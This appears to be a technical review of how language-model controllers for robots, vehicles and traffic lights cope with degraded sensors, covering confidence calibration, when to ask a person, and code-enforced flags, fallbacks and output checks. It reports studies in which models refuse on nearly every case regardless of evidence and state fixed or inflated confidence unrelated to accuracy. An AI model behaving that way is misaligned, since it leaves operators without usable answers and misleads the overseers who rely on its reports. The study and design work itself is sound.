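When a sensor is degraded, the controller can act on its best guess, consult another sensor, or stop and ask a person. The right choice depends largely on how likely the guess is to be correct. The easiest way to get that probability is to ask the model for it, but in the tests so far the stated figure has usually been a poor guide.

The most direct evidence comes from simulated robots that fail at simple tasks. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured how much each sensor reveals about a failure, then tested whether language models could find the cause and whether they asked for help at the right times.

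### Failures with known causes

When a real robot drops something, often nobody knows exactly why, so a diagnosis can't be checked. Pathak and Krishna caused the failures themselves so that they would know the correct answer. A simulated arm followed a fixed script to pick up an object and carry it somewhere, and the software introduced one fault per run. For grasp failures, it weakened the grip, made the object heavier or made the surface slippery. For detection failures, in which the robot cannot find its target, it hid the target behind something, removed it, dimmed the lights, or called the target by a name the robot had no label for. They collected 2,200 failures of each type.

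They then trained conventional classifiers to name the cause using data from a single sensor. If a classifier can do this, the data must contain the information needed to identify the cause. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better classifier might succeed. The researchers therefore tried increasingly capable image classifiers until the scores stopped improving.

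| Failure | Data | Best classifier | Always guessing the commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Force and gripper | 98.6% | 34.7% |
| Grasp | Camera | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Detection | Camera | 91.0% | 31.5% |

A classifier can also score highly by learning a shortcut. On a third type, failures to place an object in a container, the image classifier scored 99.8%, but only 60.5% from camera angles absent from its training data. One of the faults moved the container, and the classifier had learned where containers appear in the picture, so Pathak and Krishna rejected that result. The force classifier passed a comparable check, scoring at least 95% when they trained it on mild faults and tested it on severe ones, or the reverse. Anyone building a degradation detector needs similar checks, since a detector can also learn features specific to one camera position.

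The contrast between force data and images comes partly from the simulator, whose images show when an object is hidden or a room is dark but don't show grip strength, weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load, so the 54.5% may not hold for real robots.

### Refusals that depend on the order of the options

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters on 35 grasp failures and 36 detection failures. Each model received eight camera frames (Llama sometimes received only four because of memory limits), the robot's instruction and a note that the attempt had failed. It then chose from a list of possible causes, with "cannot be determined" as the last option.

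Three models refused to name a cause in most cases, and the other three nearly always named one. This difference may partly reflect the order of the answer options rather than caution. When the researchers moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning, refusals fell sharply in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tried. Qwen2.5-VL's refusals fell from 100% to between 3% and 6% on grasp failures, and from 78% to 0% on detection failures. Cosmos-Reason2's fell from 94% to 3% on detection failures, or to 25% with a different wording of the option. In the other three combinations, the models still refused at least 61% of the time.

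When the refusal option was listed first, Qwen2.5-VL picked the second option for 33 of the 35 grasp failures, whatever that option was. A designer who adds "insufficient data" to a controller's options should therefore shuffle their order during testing. If the option's position determines whether the model refuses, its refusals give no information about the sensor.

Removing the option to refuse did not produce accurate diagnoses either. On grasp failures, no model beat the strategy of always naming the most common cause, which would have scored 40.0% on the test set. The best model scored 34.3%. On detection failures, two models did beat that strategy, although Pathak and Krishna write that none did. Pixtral scored 41.7% and Cosmos3-Nano 38.9%, against 30.6% for the strategy. That is only three or four extra correct answers out of 36, and both models were far below the image classifier's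 91.0%.

The main weakness was interpreting the pictures. When the researchers described the relevant fact about the scene in one sentence, the two models they tested this way chose the right cause 90% and 100% of the time.

### Ten lines of force data

The researchers next gave the models the force data for the grasp failures as ten lines of text, including the peak force, the width of the gripper opening and the time slipping began. The table shows how often each model named the right cause when it had to choose one.

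| Model | Images | Force data as text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 31.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 31.4% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 34.3% | 48.6% | 45.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 31.4% | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.4% | 28.6% | 51.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 31.4% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

Given only the text, four of the six models beat the 40.0% baseline of always naming the most common cause. They got 16 to 19 of the 35 failures right, compared with 14 for the baseline, so luck could explain any one of these leads. The evidence that these models did better with text than with images is stronger, because they got only 11 or 12 right from the camera frames.

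All of them still scored far below the classifier's 98.6%. Pathak and Krishna point out that a short text summary loses information. But the classifier also worked from summary statistics, and it had the advantage of training on a large set of labelled failures. For a fault that engineers can reproduce many times, a small classifier is likely to be the better tool.

Adding a second source can also make a model perform worse. Llama's entire gain disappeared when it received camera frames along with the force data, so for that model it would be better to leave the frames out.

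### Fifty per cent, every time

Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 both answered "cannot be determined" on every grasp failure, with stated confidence of 50% and 100% respectively. The prompt asked how confident they were in the chosen option, so the figures refer to that answer. Being certain that a camera cannot reveal the cause may be reasonable for this type of failure, but a robot cannot use a confidence figure that never changes to decide when to ask for help.

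Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish two things "good confidence" can mean, calibration and discrimination. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. A robot that has to choose which decisions to check needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

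The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that language models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation of a model with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. A robot with similar confidence scores would have to ask many needless questions to reach the same error rate.

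Stated confidence did not improve when the models in the failing-robot study had force data and were right about half the time. Pixtral tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.44 between confidence and being right. The probability it assigned to its answer token was more useful, with a correlation of +0.50. Software can read such probabilities directly from open models, but Pixtral was the only model in the study whose probability was informative.

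*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the same two signals on degraded photographs. Two models with about 2 billion parameters each identified the dishes in 100 food photographs from four options, under six kinds of damage at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

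Ferdous concludes that the model's internal token probability is a much better signal than its stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 or more in most conditions. Some of those scores are weak evidence, because a model that is 99% accurate on 100 pictures has made only one mistake. The result is more credible under heavy glare, blur and loss of resolution, where the model made 7 to 13 mistakes and token probability still scored 0.91 to 0.96. In severe low light, where the model made 78 mistakes, token probability scored only 0.62, no better than stated confidence at 0.68. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model, which amounts to a degradation flag.

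Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence may not make that confidence depend more on its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested how far the confidence stated by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model depends on the reasoning it has just written. Changing parts of that reasoning left the model's stated confidence in what it saw almost the same in 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training, and in 70% to 79% afterward.

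### Larger models on damaged input

Tests of larger models also found overconfidence, although none used live sensor data. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that 11 popular models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If this carries over to sensors, a model would become overconfident just when fog made its camera unreliable, because fog turns an easy question into a hard one.

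In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged the text, pictures or sound in 273 questions while keeping them understandable to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.6% with heavy image noise. In four models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. Every model's prompt included a warning that the evidence might be degraded, but no degradation flag identifying the damaged source.

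*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with video, sound and text that are all about the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaces one or more of them with material about something else. When two were replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but the probability it assigned to its answers fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

The answer key for that condition is debatable, because the three sources usually show three different things and a model has no obvious reason to prefer the one that the researchers left unchanged. But a three-way conflict is a poor basis for 98.5% confidence, whatever the right answer is. When the researchers replaced all three sources, people declined to answer about 98% of the time and Gemini 2.5 about 60%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised most models' confidence to nearly 100% in every condition.

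### When a question is worth its cost

Even a well-calibrated probability does not settle whether to ask, because that also depends on what a mistake costs. Pathak and Krishna measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong one costs 10 more, because the robot has to undo it and start again, so the total is 11. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected cost of acting is:

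act = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Asking a person costs 3 for the interruption. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a vague reply, the robot has to fall back on its own diagnosis:

ask = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two losses are equal when 11 − 10p = 6 − 1.5p, which gives p = 5 / 8.5, or 58.8%. The robot should ask when its accuracy is below that.

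| Chance that the robot's diagnosis is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 58.8% | 5.1 | 5.1 | Either |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

The accuracy below which the robot should ask depends on the costs. If a question costs 1, the threshold is 82%. At a cost of 6 it falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. If a wrong repair cost 100 extra instead of 10, the same calculation would raise the threshold to about 91%.

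A degradation flag changes p in this calculation. Suppose a robot's diagnoses are right 80% of the time with a clear camera and 40% with a fogged one. The robot should act when the camera is clear and ask when the flag is set. The designer can work out this rule in advance from the two measured accuracies, without relying on the model's stated confidence.

The formula assumes that the robot can undo its mistakes and that a person has time to reply. Neither is true of the car closing on the lorry in fog. Slowing down would at least leave more time to check the radar again.

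### Checking another sensor first

Reading another sensor is often cheaper than interrupting someone. Pathak and Krishna set the cost of consulting the force data at 0.5, after which the model has to choose a repair. If q is its accuracy with the extra data, the expected cost is 0.5 + 11 − 10q. These are the costs for Qwen2.5-VL on grasp failures, using its measured accuracies of 31.4% from images and 51.4% from images and force data together:

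| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act on the images | 7.9 |
| Read the force data, then act | 6.4 |
| Ask, if a question costs 3 | 5.5 |
| Ask, if a question costs 6 | 8.5 |

Asking is best when the penalty for a question is 3, and reading the force data is best when the penalty is 6. The same is true for InternVL3, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano. Reading the force data is never worthwhile for Cosmos-Reason2, which could not use it, or for Llama as tested, because it received the text together with the camera frames.

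If a conventional classifier read the force data instead, its 98.6% accuracy would reduce the expected cost to about 1.6. This is lower than the expected cost of asking this person, even if the question itself added no cost, because the person is right only 80% of the time. The classifier's accuracy figure applies only to faults like those in its training data. For a new kind of fault, a person may still be the only source that can help.

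### Asking at any price

None of the six models properly matched how often it asked to the stated cost of a question. On grasp failures, a model with their accuracy should always ask when a question costs 1 or 3 and never ask when it costs 6 or 10. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every cost, while Llama asked in 19% to 29% of cases. InternVL3 moved in the right direction, from asking in 97% of cases at the lowest cost to 77% at the highest, where it should never have asked.

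How often Cosmos-Reason2 asked depended on the wording of the prompt. It asked in up to 89% of cases when the prompt listed the costs, but in only 11% when the prompt told it to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold. The lower rate makes sense because the model always states 100% confidence, so it applied a sound rule to an inflated estimate of its chance of being right.

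The four models with enough data to judge were no better than the baseline on their own, but they found the right cause 70% to 81% of the time when they asked a simulated person. Most of the improvement came from that person's replies, which were right 80% of the time and used nearly the same words as the list of causes. When the reply only implied the cause, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy after asking fell from 78.8% to 53.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77.1% to 48.0% for Cosmos3-Nano. A real operator would often talk like that, so buttons with fixed replies might work better than free speech.

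Larger commercial models have the opposite fault when they plan a robot's actions, and rarely stop to ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), models received photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some referred to missing objects, and others needed a sensor the robot did not have, such as "Does the orange smell bad?" The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did so on 16.5%. When GPT-5.4 had no sense of touch, it sometimes still planned to squeeze or lift the object, as if it could feel the result. Allowing it to reason more made it hold back less often.

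Telling the models explicitly that they could hold back raised the rate at which they did so from 18.2% to 90.8% for the Gemini robotics model and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt strongly changed their behaviour, but the results don't show whether they became better at judging when to hold back, because every instruction in the test called for it. A robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, most requests are reasonable. In a survey for *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), about 32% of the questions people put to a household robot could not be answered from the available evidence.

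### From KnowNo to robots that ask for retraining

Robotics researchers have tried to replace stated confidence with a threshold they set from test results. The best-known early method is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and a statistical method called conformal prediction determines which to keep. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

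Suppose the designers want the right action to remain after this step at least 85% of the time, and have 99 practice scenes in which they know the right action. They record the probability the model gave to the right action in each scene, then find the highest threshold that at least 85 of the 99 probabilities reach, which might be 0.2. If the robot is then told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model might give the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4. Both are above 0.2, so the robot asks which one. This method can still work with an overconfident model, because overconfidence in the practice scenes lowers the threshold. The robot then asks more questions, however, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner specifically to reduce them.

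The 85% guarantee covers how often the right action is among those kept, but not how burdensome a question or how serious a mistake would be. KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, describes the results in words, and adds "none of the above" to the list. If that is the only option kept, the robot asks a person to guide the arm and later trains on the correction.

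On a real robot arm, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibrated confidence, and training on the corrections added another 15. Each success rate came from 20 trials, so each 15-point gain equals three more successful trials. The system also needed less physical help than two existing methods.

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate separately whether the instruction is clear, whether the task is familiar and how likely the plan is to succeed. Separate estimates are useful because each problem calls for a different response. For example, asking a person for clarification will not help if the instruction is already clear but the plan is likely to fail. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026),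 which deals with models that output movements directly, sets the threshold for asking from complete runs of a task, because a doubtful early movement can ruin everything after it. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that such models generally cannot answer a question about their own confidence, and that a robot has to detect trouble before the movement is finished.

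These methods mostly address unclear instructions and limited skills, and a degraded sensor can undermine them. The guarantee from conformal prediction holds only if new scenes resemble the practice scenes. In Ferdous's test, severe low light cut Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 77 percentage points but its internal confidence by less than 6. If the threshold were set in good light, a model like that could keep only one option, the wrong one, and act on it without asking.

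One remedy is to collect practice scenes for each degraded state and use the threshold that matches the flag, but this takes a lot of data. Yuan and colleagues used 80 labelled examples for calibration. A system with four sensors, such as ENWAR 3.0, has 15 combinations with at least one flag, so covering them all with 80 examples each would take 1,200 more.

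## Enforcing a flag in software

A designer who lacks the data for separate thresholds can still enforce a flag in ordinary code, which behaves the same way whatever the language model outputs. The code can use the flag to change the prompt, the data, the list of permitted actions or the final check before an action.

### Four places to apply a flag

The table compares them for the foggy road, where the camera has a flag and the radar detects a lorry 41 metres ahead.

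| Where the flag acts | Example | What it guarantees | What it costs | If the flag is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in the prompt | "Camera degraded, rely on the radar" | The model receives the sentence | Nothing, because every reading stays in the prompt | The model may obey the flag or notice the mistake |
| Masking | Code deletes the camera's line | The camera's reading cannot affect the decision | Any information the camera still provides | The model loses a healthy sensor |
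| Restricted actions | Code removes "keep speed" from the options | The car will not keep its speed | Options that may sometimes be right | The car slows down needlessly |
| Output check | Code rejects any speed too high to stop within the radar's distance | No action that breaks the rule goes ahead | Time, and good actions that the rule did not foresee | The check blocks sound actions |

Masking a flagged camera reading works only if the code also removes everything it computed from that camera. A combined distance, a trend or a stored note from ten seconds ago can bring the reading back into the prompt. If the code restricts the model's actions instead, the flagged reading can still influence its choice between allowed actions such as "slow down" and "stop".

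If the detector misses a fault, no flag appears and none of the four measures takes effect. Only limits that do not depend on the flag, such as a top speed, still apply.

Code can also replace masked readings with estimates. *MDRC* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reconstructs the readings of flagged traffic sensors before a conventional signal controller receives them. In one test, the researchers switched off six of twelve roadside detector channels and estimated the missing values from the other channels, the four previous readings and the last signal phase. In simulations with failed sensors, the method cut average travel time by 12.75%. Li and colleagues assume that the flag is right and did not test it with a real detector. A false flag would cause the software to replace a good reading with an estimate, which could remove a real but unusual traffic jam from the data. Reconstructed values need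 the label "estimated" in a prompt.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) checks each action that a language model proposes for a chemical plant. The checks cover whether the evidence is valid, whether the model has the authority to act and whether a simulation predicts harm. Failing any one check rules the action out, however well it does on the others. The input includes sensor-trust flags, and "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions when the evidence is poor. The framework comes with two example plants but no results for any model.

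### Retries and blind spots

Letting a model try again after a rejection can weaken a check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the example of a check that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one unsafe action is about 40% after ten unsafe proposals (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% after fifty. To avoid this, they work out the whole set of permitted actions before the model proposes anything. The number of retries then doesn't affect the remaining risk, which is that the set itself contains an unsafe action.

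No check can make up for what the sensors fail to show. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that call for different decisions, such as an empty road and a hidden lorry:

usefulness ≤ risk + δ

Usefulness is how often the check permits an action when it is safe, and risk is how often it permits the action when it is unsafe. δ measures how well the sensor data separate the two situations, from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the healthy camera reported an obstacle on 95% of blocked roads and 5% of empty ones, so its δ is 0.90. The degraded camera reported one on 60% of blocked roads and 40% of empty ones, so its δ is 0.20. If the designer accepts a risk of 5%, a check using one report from the healthy camera can let the car keep its speed on at most 95% of empty roads. The limit is 25% with the degraded camera and 5% with a blind one.

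### A traffic-signal controller with a fallback

Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, combines several of these measures at a simulated four-way junction.

1. Every ten seconds, software collects the queue length, waiting time, vehicle count, speed and lane occupancy on each approach. A small neural network uses the last two minutes of data to forecast the next minute.
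2. A conventional controller scores each signal phase by the forecast demand it would serve. The phase with the highest score becomes the candidate action, such as extending the north-south green.
3. The software calls the language model only if queues or waiting times have risen sharply, or if the two best phases have nearly equal scores.
4. The model receives a JSON object with the current state, the forecast, the candidate action and the timing limits.
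5. It must reply in a fixed JSON format that includes an action, a duration, a risk level and an explanation. If the reply does not fit the format, the software discards it and uses the candidate action.
6. A safety filter tests every action against the rules, which include a green light of 10 to 45 seconds, a 3-second yellow and protection for pedestrians. If the light has been green for 25 seconds and the model asks for 30 more, the filter cuts the extension to 20.

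The format check catches a malformed reply but not a bad decision in the right format. The reply also has a field for the model's own safety check, which the system should ignore because the filter checks safety.

The design is weaker against sensor faults. The example prompt has no field for sensor quality, and the fallback controller uses the same readings as the model. If a queue detector sticks at two cars, the forecast and the candidate action will both be wrong. The software may not even call the model, because the queue never appears to grow. The filter would still guarantee legal signal timings, but the light could be green for an empty road while a long queue waits on another.

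Shi labels all the figures in the results section as illustrative and says that real simulation outputs should replace them. In these figures, adding the language model cuts waiting time by 14.4% during a sudden surge in traffic, and 4.8% of decisions break a rule without the filter. The figures are therefore no evidence that the language model added anything to the conventional controller.

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) simulated a similar design in *Virtual Traffic Police*. A language model adjusted the weight that a conventional controller gave each lane, while the controller still chose the lights. After a car accident in heavy traffic, average delay fell from 305.5 to 232.3 seconds, but for road works it fell only from 140.2 to 134.7. Results also depended on the prompt. For road works in moderate traffic, with a different conventional controller, a basic prompt increased the delay from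 54.8 to 59.8 seconds, while the full system reduced it to 49.5.

Part of the gain probably came from extra information rather than from the language model. The model received the type and location of each incident, but the conventional controller working alone did not. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the right response was to set a blocked lane's weight to zero. A one-line rule could do this with the same information, but they did not test one.

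A fallback can also hide the failure that triggered it. *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn messages about ambulances into 16 yes/no priorities for a traffic controller. If the model times out, the software sets all 16 to zero and the controller keeps working from queues and waiting times. But all zeros also means there is no emergency, so a separate "priority unknown" status would be safer.

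### Masking or down-weighting

Code can give a partly degraded sensor less weight instead of removing it. This has to happen in the software that combines the readings, before the prompt is built.

As in the earlier sensor-fusion example, the radar and the camera each have a typical error of 2 metres, and fog raises the camera's error to 6 metres. Suppose that the errors are independent and that fog sometimes also makes the lorry look 20 metres farther away than it is. The table gives the average squared error of the combined distance in square metres. Squaring gives large errors more weight.

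| Actual state of the camera | Equal weights (no flag) | Camera at one tenth | Camera masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Noisy | 10.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Noisy and 20 metres too far | 110.0 | 7.6 | 4.0 |

A false flag on a healthy camera adds 1.3 to the error with down-weighting and 2.0 with masking. If the fault is only noise, missing it makes the error 6.4 higher than with down-weighting and 6.0 higher than with masking. Down-weighting is therefore better in both cases, but masking is better once the camera's constant error exceeds about 6.3 metres.

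The choice between masking and down-weighting depends on the mix of faults that trigger the flags. If a third of flags are false, as in the earlier example of a 99% accurate detector, down-weighting has the lower average error when fewer than about 13% of all flags mark the 20-metre error. Above that share, masking has the lower average error.

The costs also determine how sensitive the detector should be. With noise as the only fault, raising a flag is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds this threshold:

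threshold = cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a missed fault)

This gives 2.0 / 8.0, or 25%, for masking, and 1.28 / 7.68, or 17%, for down-weighting. Because false flags do less harm with down-weighting, the designer can raise flags earlier and miss fewer faults.

### Adjusting reliance to the model's record

The same reasoning can apply to the language model, which is also an imperfect component. In their review, Samani and Atkeson propose estimating a model's reliability from its record and adjusting how far the system relies on it, using methods developed for noisy sensors and faulty software. The system can change whether the model or another source makes the decision, how much weight the model's answer gets, when to query the model, and whether to check its answer. It can also stop acting on an answer partway through or limit the model's options.

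Samani and Atkeson describe their rules in words. In symbols, their rule for when to check an answer is:

e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × r × V

Here e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong answers the check catches, and L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Each check costs c, r is the share of good answers it rejects, and V is the cost of losing a good answer.

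In one example, GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It caught only 7 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 0.07 × L > c + 0.01 × V, where L is the loss from carrying out an invalid plan, c is the loss from running a check, and V is the loss from rejecting a valid plan. If c is 1 and V is 5, L must exceed 15. With a conventional validator that caught all 45 invalid plans and rejected no valid ones, L would only have to exceed 2.2.

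Reliability can also change, for instance after a model update, so one of the methods gives older results less weight:

reliability = Σ(γᵏ × result) / Σγᵏ

Software can estimate a model's current reliability with a weighted average of its past decisions, scoring each right decision 1 and each wrong one 0. A decision made k decisions ago gets a weight of γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1, so recent decisions count more. If a model gets 90 of 100 decisions right, with the errors spread evenly, and then gets ten wrong in a row, its plain average is still 82%. With γ at 0.9, the weighted average drops to about 31%, which could trigger a switch to another controller. Keeping a separate average for each combination of flags would also show whether the model does worse when the camera is flagged.

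These estimates need a steady supply of outcomes. A system that stops checking a good model will not detect when the model gets worse, so Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample. They note that studies of this approach are few, and their examples come mostly from optimisation, planning and search rather than live control. Where even rare errors matter, they recommend an independently verified check on every action.

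### When every sensor has a flag

If every sensor is flagged, masking leaves the model with no readings, and many models invent a scene when they have nothing to describe. In that case, the code should skip the model and move to a safe state the designer chose in advance.

Engineers often build this switch with the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller can be less capable than the untrusted one, as long as it keeps the system safe or returns it to safety.

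The safe controller often needs sensors too, which is a problem when all of them are suspect. Traffic lights can fall back on a fixed timetable, which needs no detectors. A car in fog has no equally good option. It can slow down gently with its hazard lights on, but stopping in a live lane is dangerous, and reaching the hard shoulder requires knowing roughly where it is. The designer may therefore have to make the car switch to the safe controller while one sensor still works. Stopping can also be unsafe in a chemical plant, where a reactor that is losing its cooling can overheat while the controller waits.

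### A flag that changes while the model is writing

A flag that was correct in the prompt can be out of date by the time the model finishes. Even ENWAR 3.0's short requests can take 222.7 milliseconds. Suppose the model in the foggy car takes two seconds to answer. In that time the gap to the lorry, closing at 9 metres per second, shrinks from 41 to 23 metres, and the radar could fail. The final check must use the distance and flags current when the action is executed, not the copies in the prompt.

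The delay between observation and action grows when a model plans several actions at once, as many robot models do. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a robot receives ten actions and carries out five before it switches to a new plan. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) points out that every action rests on an observation at least as old as the model's delay. If the model's delay is three control steps, the last of five actions depends on data seven steps old. In a simulated test with moving objects, *RAVEL* (2026) increased the age of the camera image from two steps to eight, and the success rate fell from 46.9% to 31.1%.

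*DynamicVLA* (2026) discards actions whose time has passed before the model finishes. But an action can be on time and still depend on a sensor that has just failed, so the code should check the flags before each action, not once per plan.

Each flag needs its own timestamp and expiry time. If a new flag appears after the prompt is sent, the code should block actions that need the flagged sensor. If a flag clears after the prompt is sent, a cautious action can usually go ahead, and the model can correct it at the next prompt. If a flag expires without an update, the code should treat the sensor's status as unknown, because the detector may have crashed.

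### Who writes the flag

A false "valid" label can cause serious harm, as it did on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official investigation, found that one of the Airbus A330's three air-data units sent false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) and marked them as valid. The unit marked some of its other data as invalid, but its self-tests could not detect this fault.

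As a second defence, the flight computers compared the three units and, if one differed from the others, used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and when that happened the computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 119 people were hurt. The ATSB called the method generally very effective, with only this one failure in over 28 million flight hours, so the accident is not a reason to avoid comparing sensors. But a unit that reports on its own health can get both the reading and the flag wrong, and a fixed holding time can end just as another bad value arrives.

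There are more ways for a false flag to reach a language model. A driver's message, a retrieved manual or the model's own earlier output could contain the words "camera status: normal". Misra and colleagues argue that trust in evidence should depend on its source, not on how the model describes it. In practice, only the detector should be able to write the flag, and the final check should read it directly from the detector rather than from the prompt.

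### The case for leaving some judgement to the model

Fixed rules handle only the faults that somebody foresaw. If mud covers one corner of a camera image, masking the camera discards the whole image, but a model given the mud's location could still use the rest. A model can also read a mechanic's note that somebody knocked the radar out of alignment this morning, which may never become a flag. If one monitor reports that a camera's image is sharp and another reports that it conflicts with the radar, a model could use the weather report or the mechanic's note to judge which monitor is more likely to be right.

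Evidence on whether models do this well is mixed. Wei and colleagues tested a system on an incident with no similar case in its database, and its first attempt got 84% of elderly pedestrians across the road in time. Its second attempt, after feedback, got 99% across, but a safety system may not get a second attempt.

*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model knew which sensor readings go with which machine faults. The model answered 55% of the questions correctly, while a search method with no language model got 73%. Extra training raised the model's score to 88%, but the trained model got only 43% on an altered version of the same test. A larger model might do better, but a high score on familiar faults is weak evidence of how well a model will handle new ones.

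One compromise is to let the model add caution but not remove it. The model could request a second reading, treat an unflagged radar as unreliable because of the mechanic's note, or hand the decision to a person, but it could not clear a flag or re-enable a forbidden action. Misra and colleagues apply a similar rule to authority, which can shrink when evidence is poor but cannot grow merely because the model reports needing more. However, a model that correctly identifies a false flag cannot override it, so the car still slows down until the detector or a person clears the flag.
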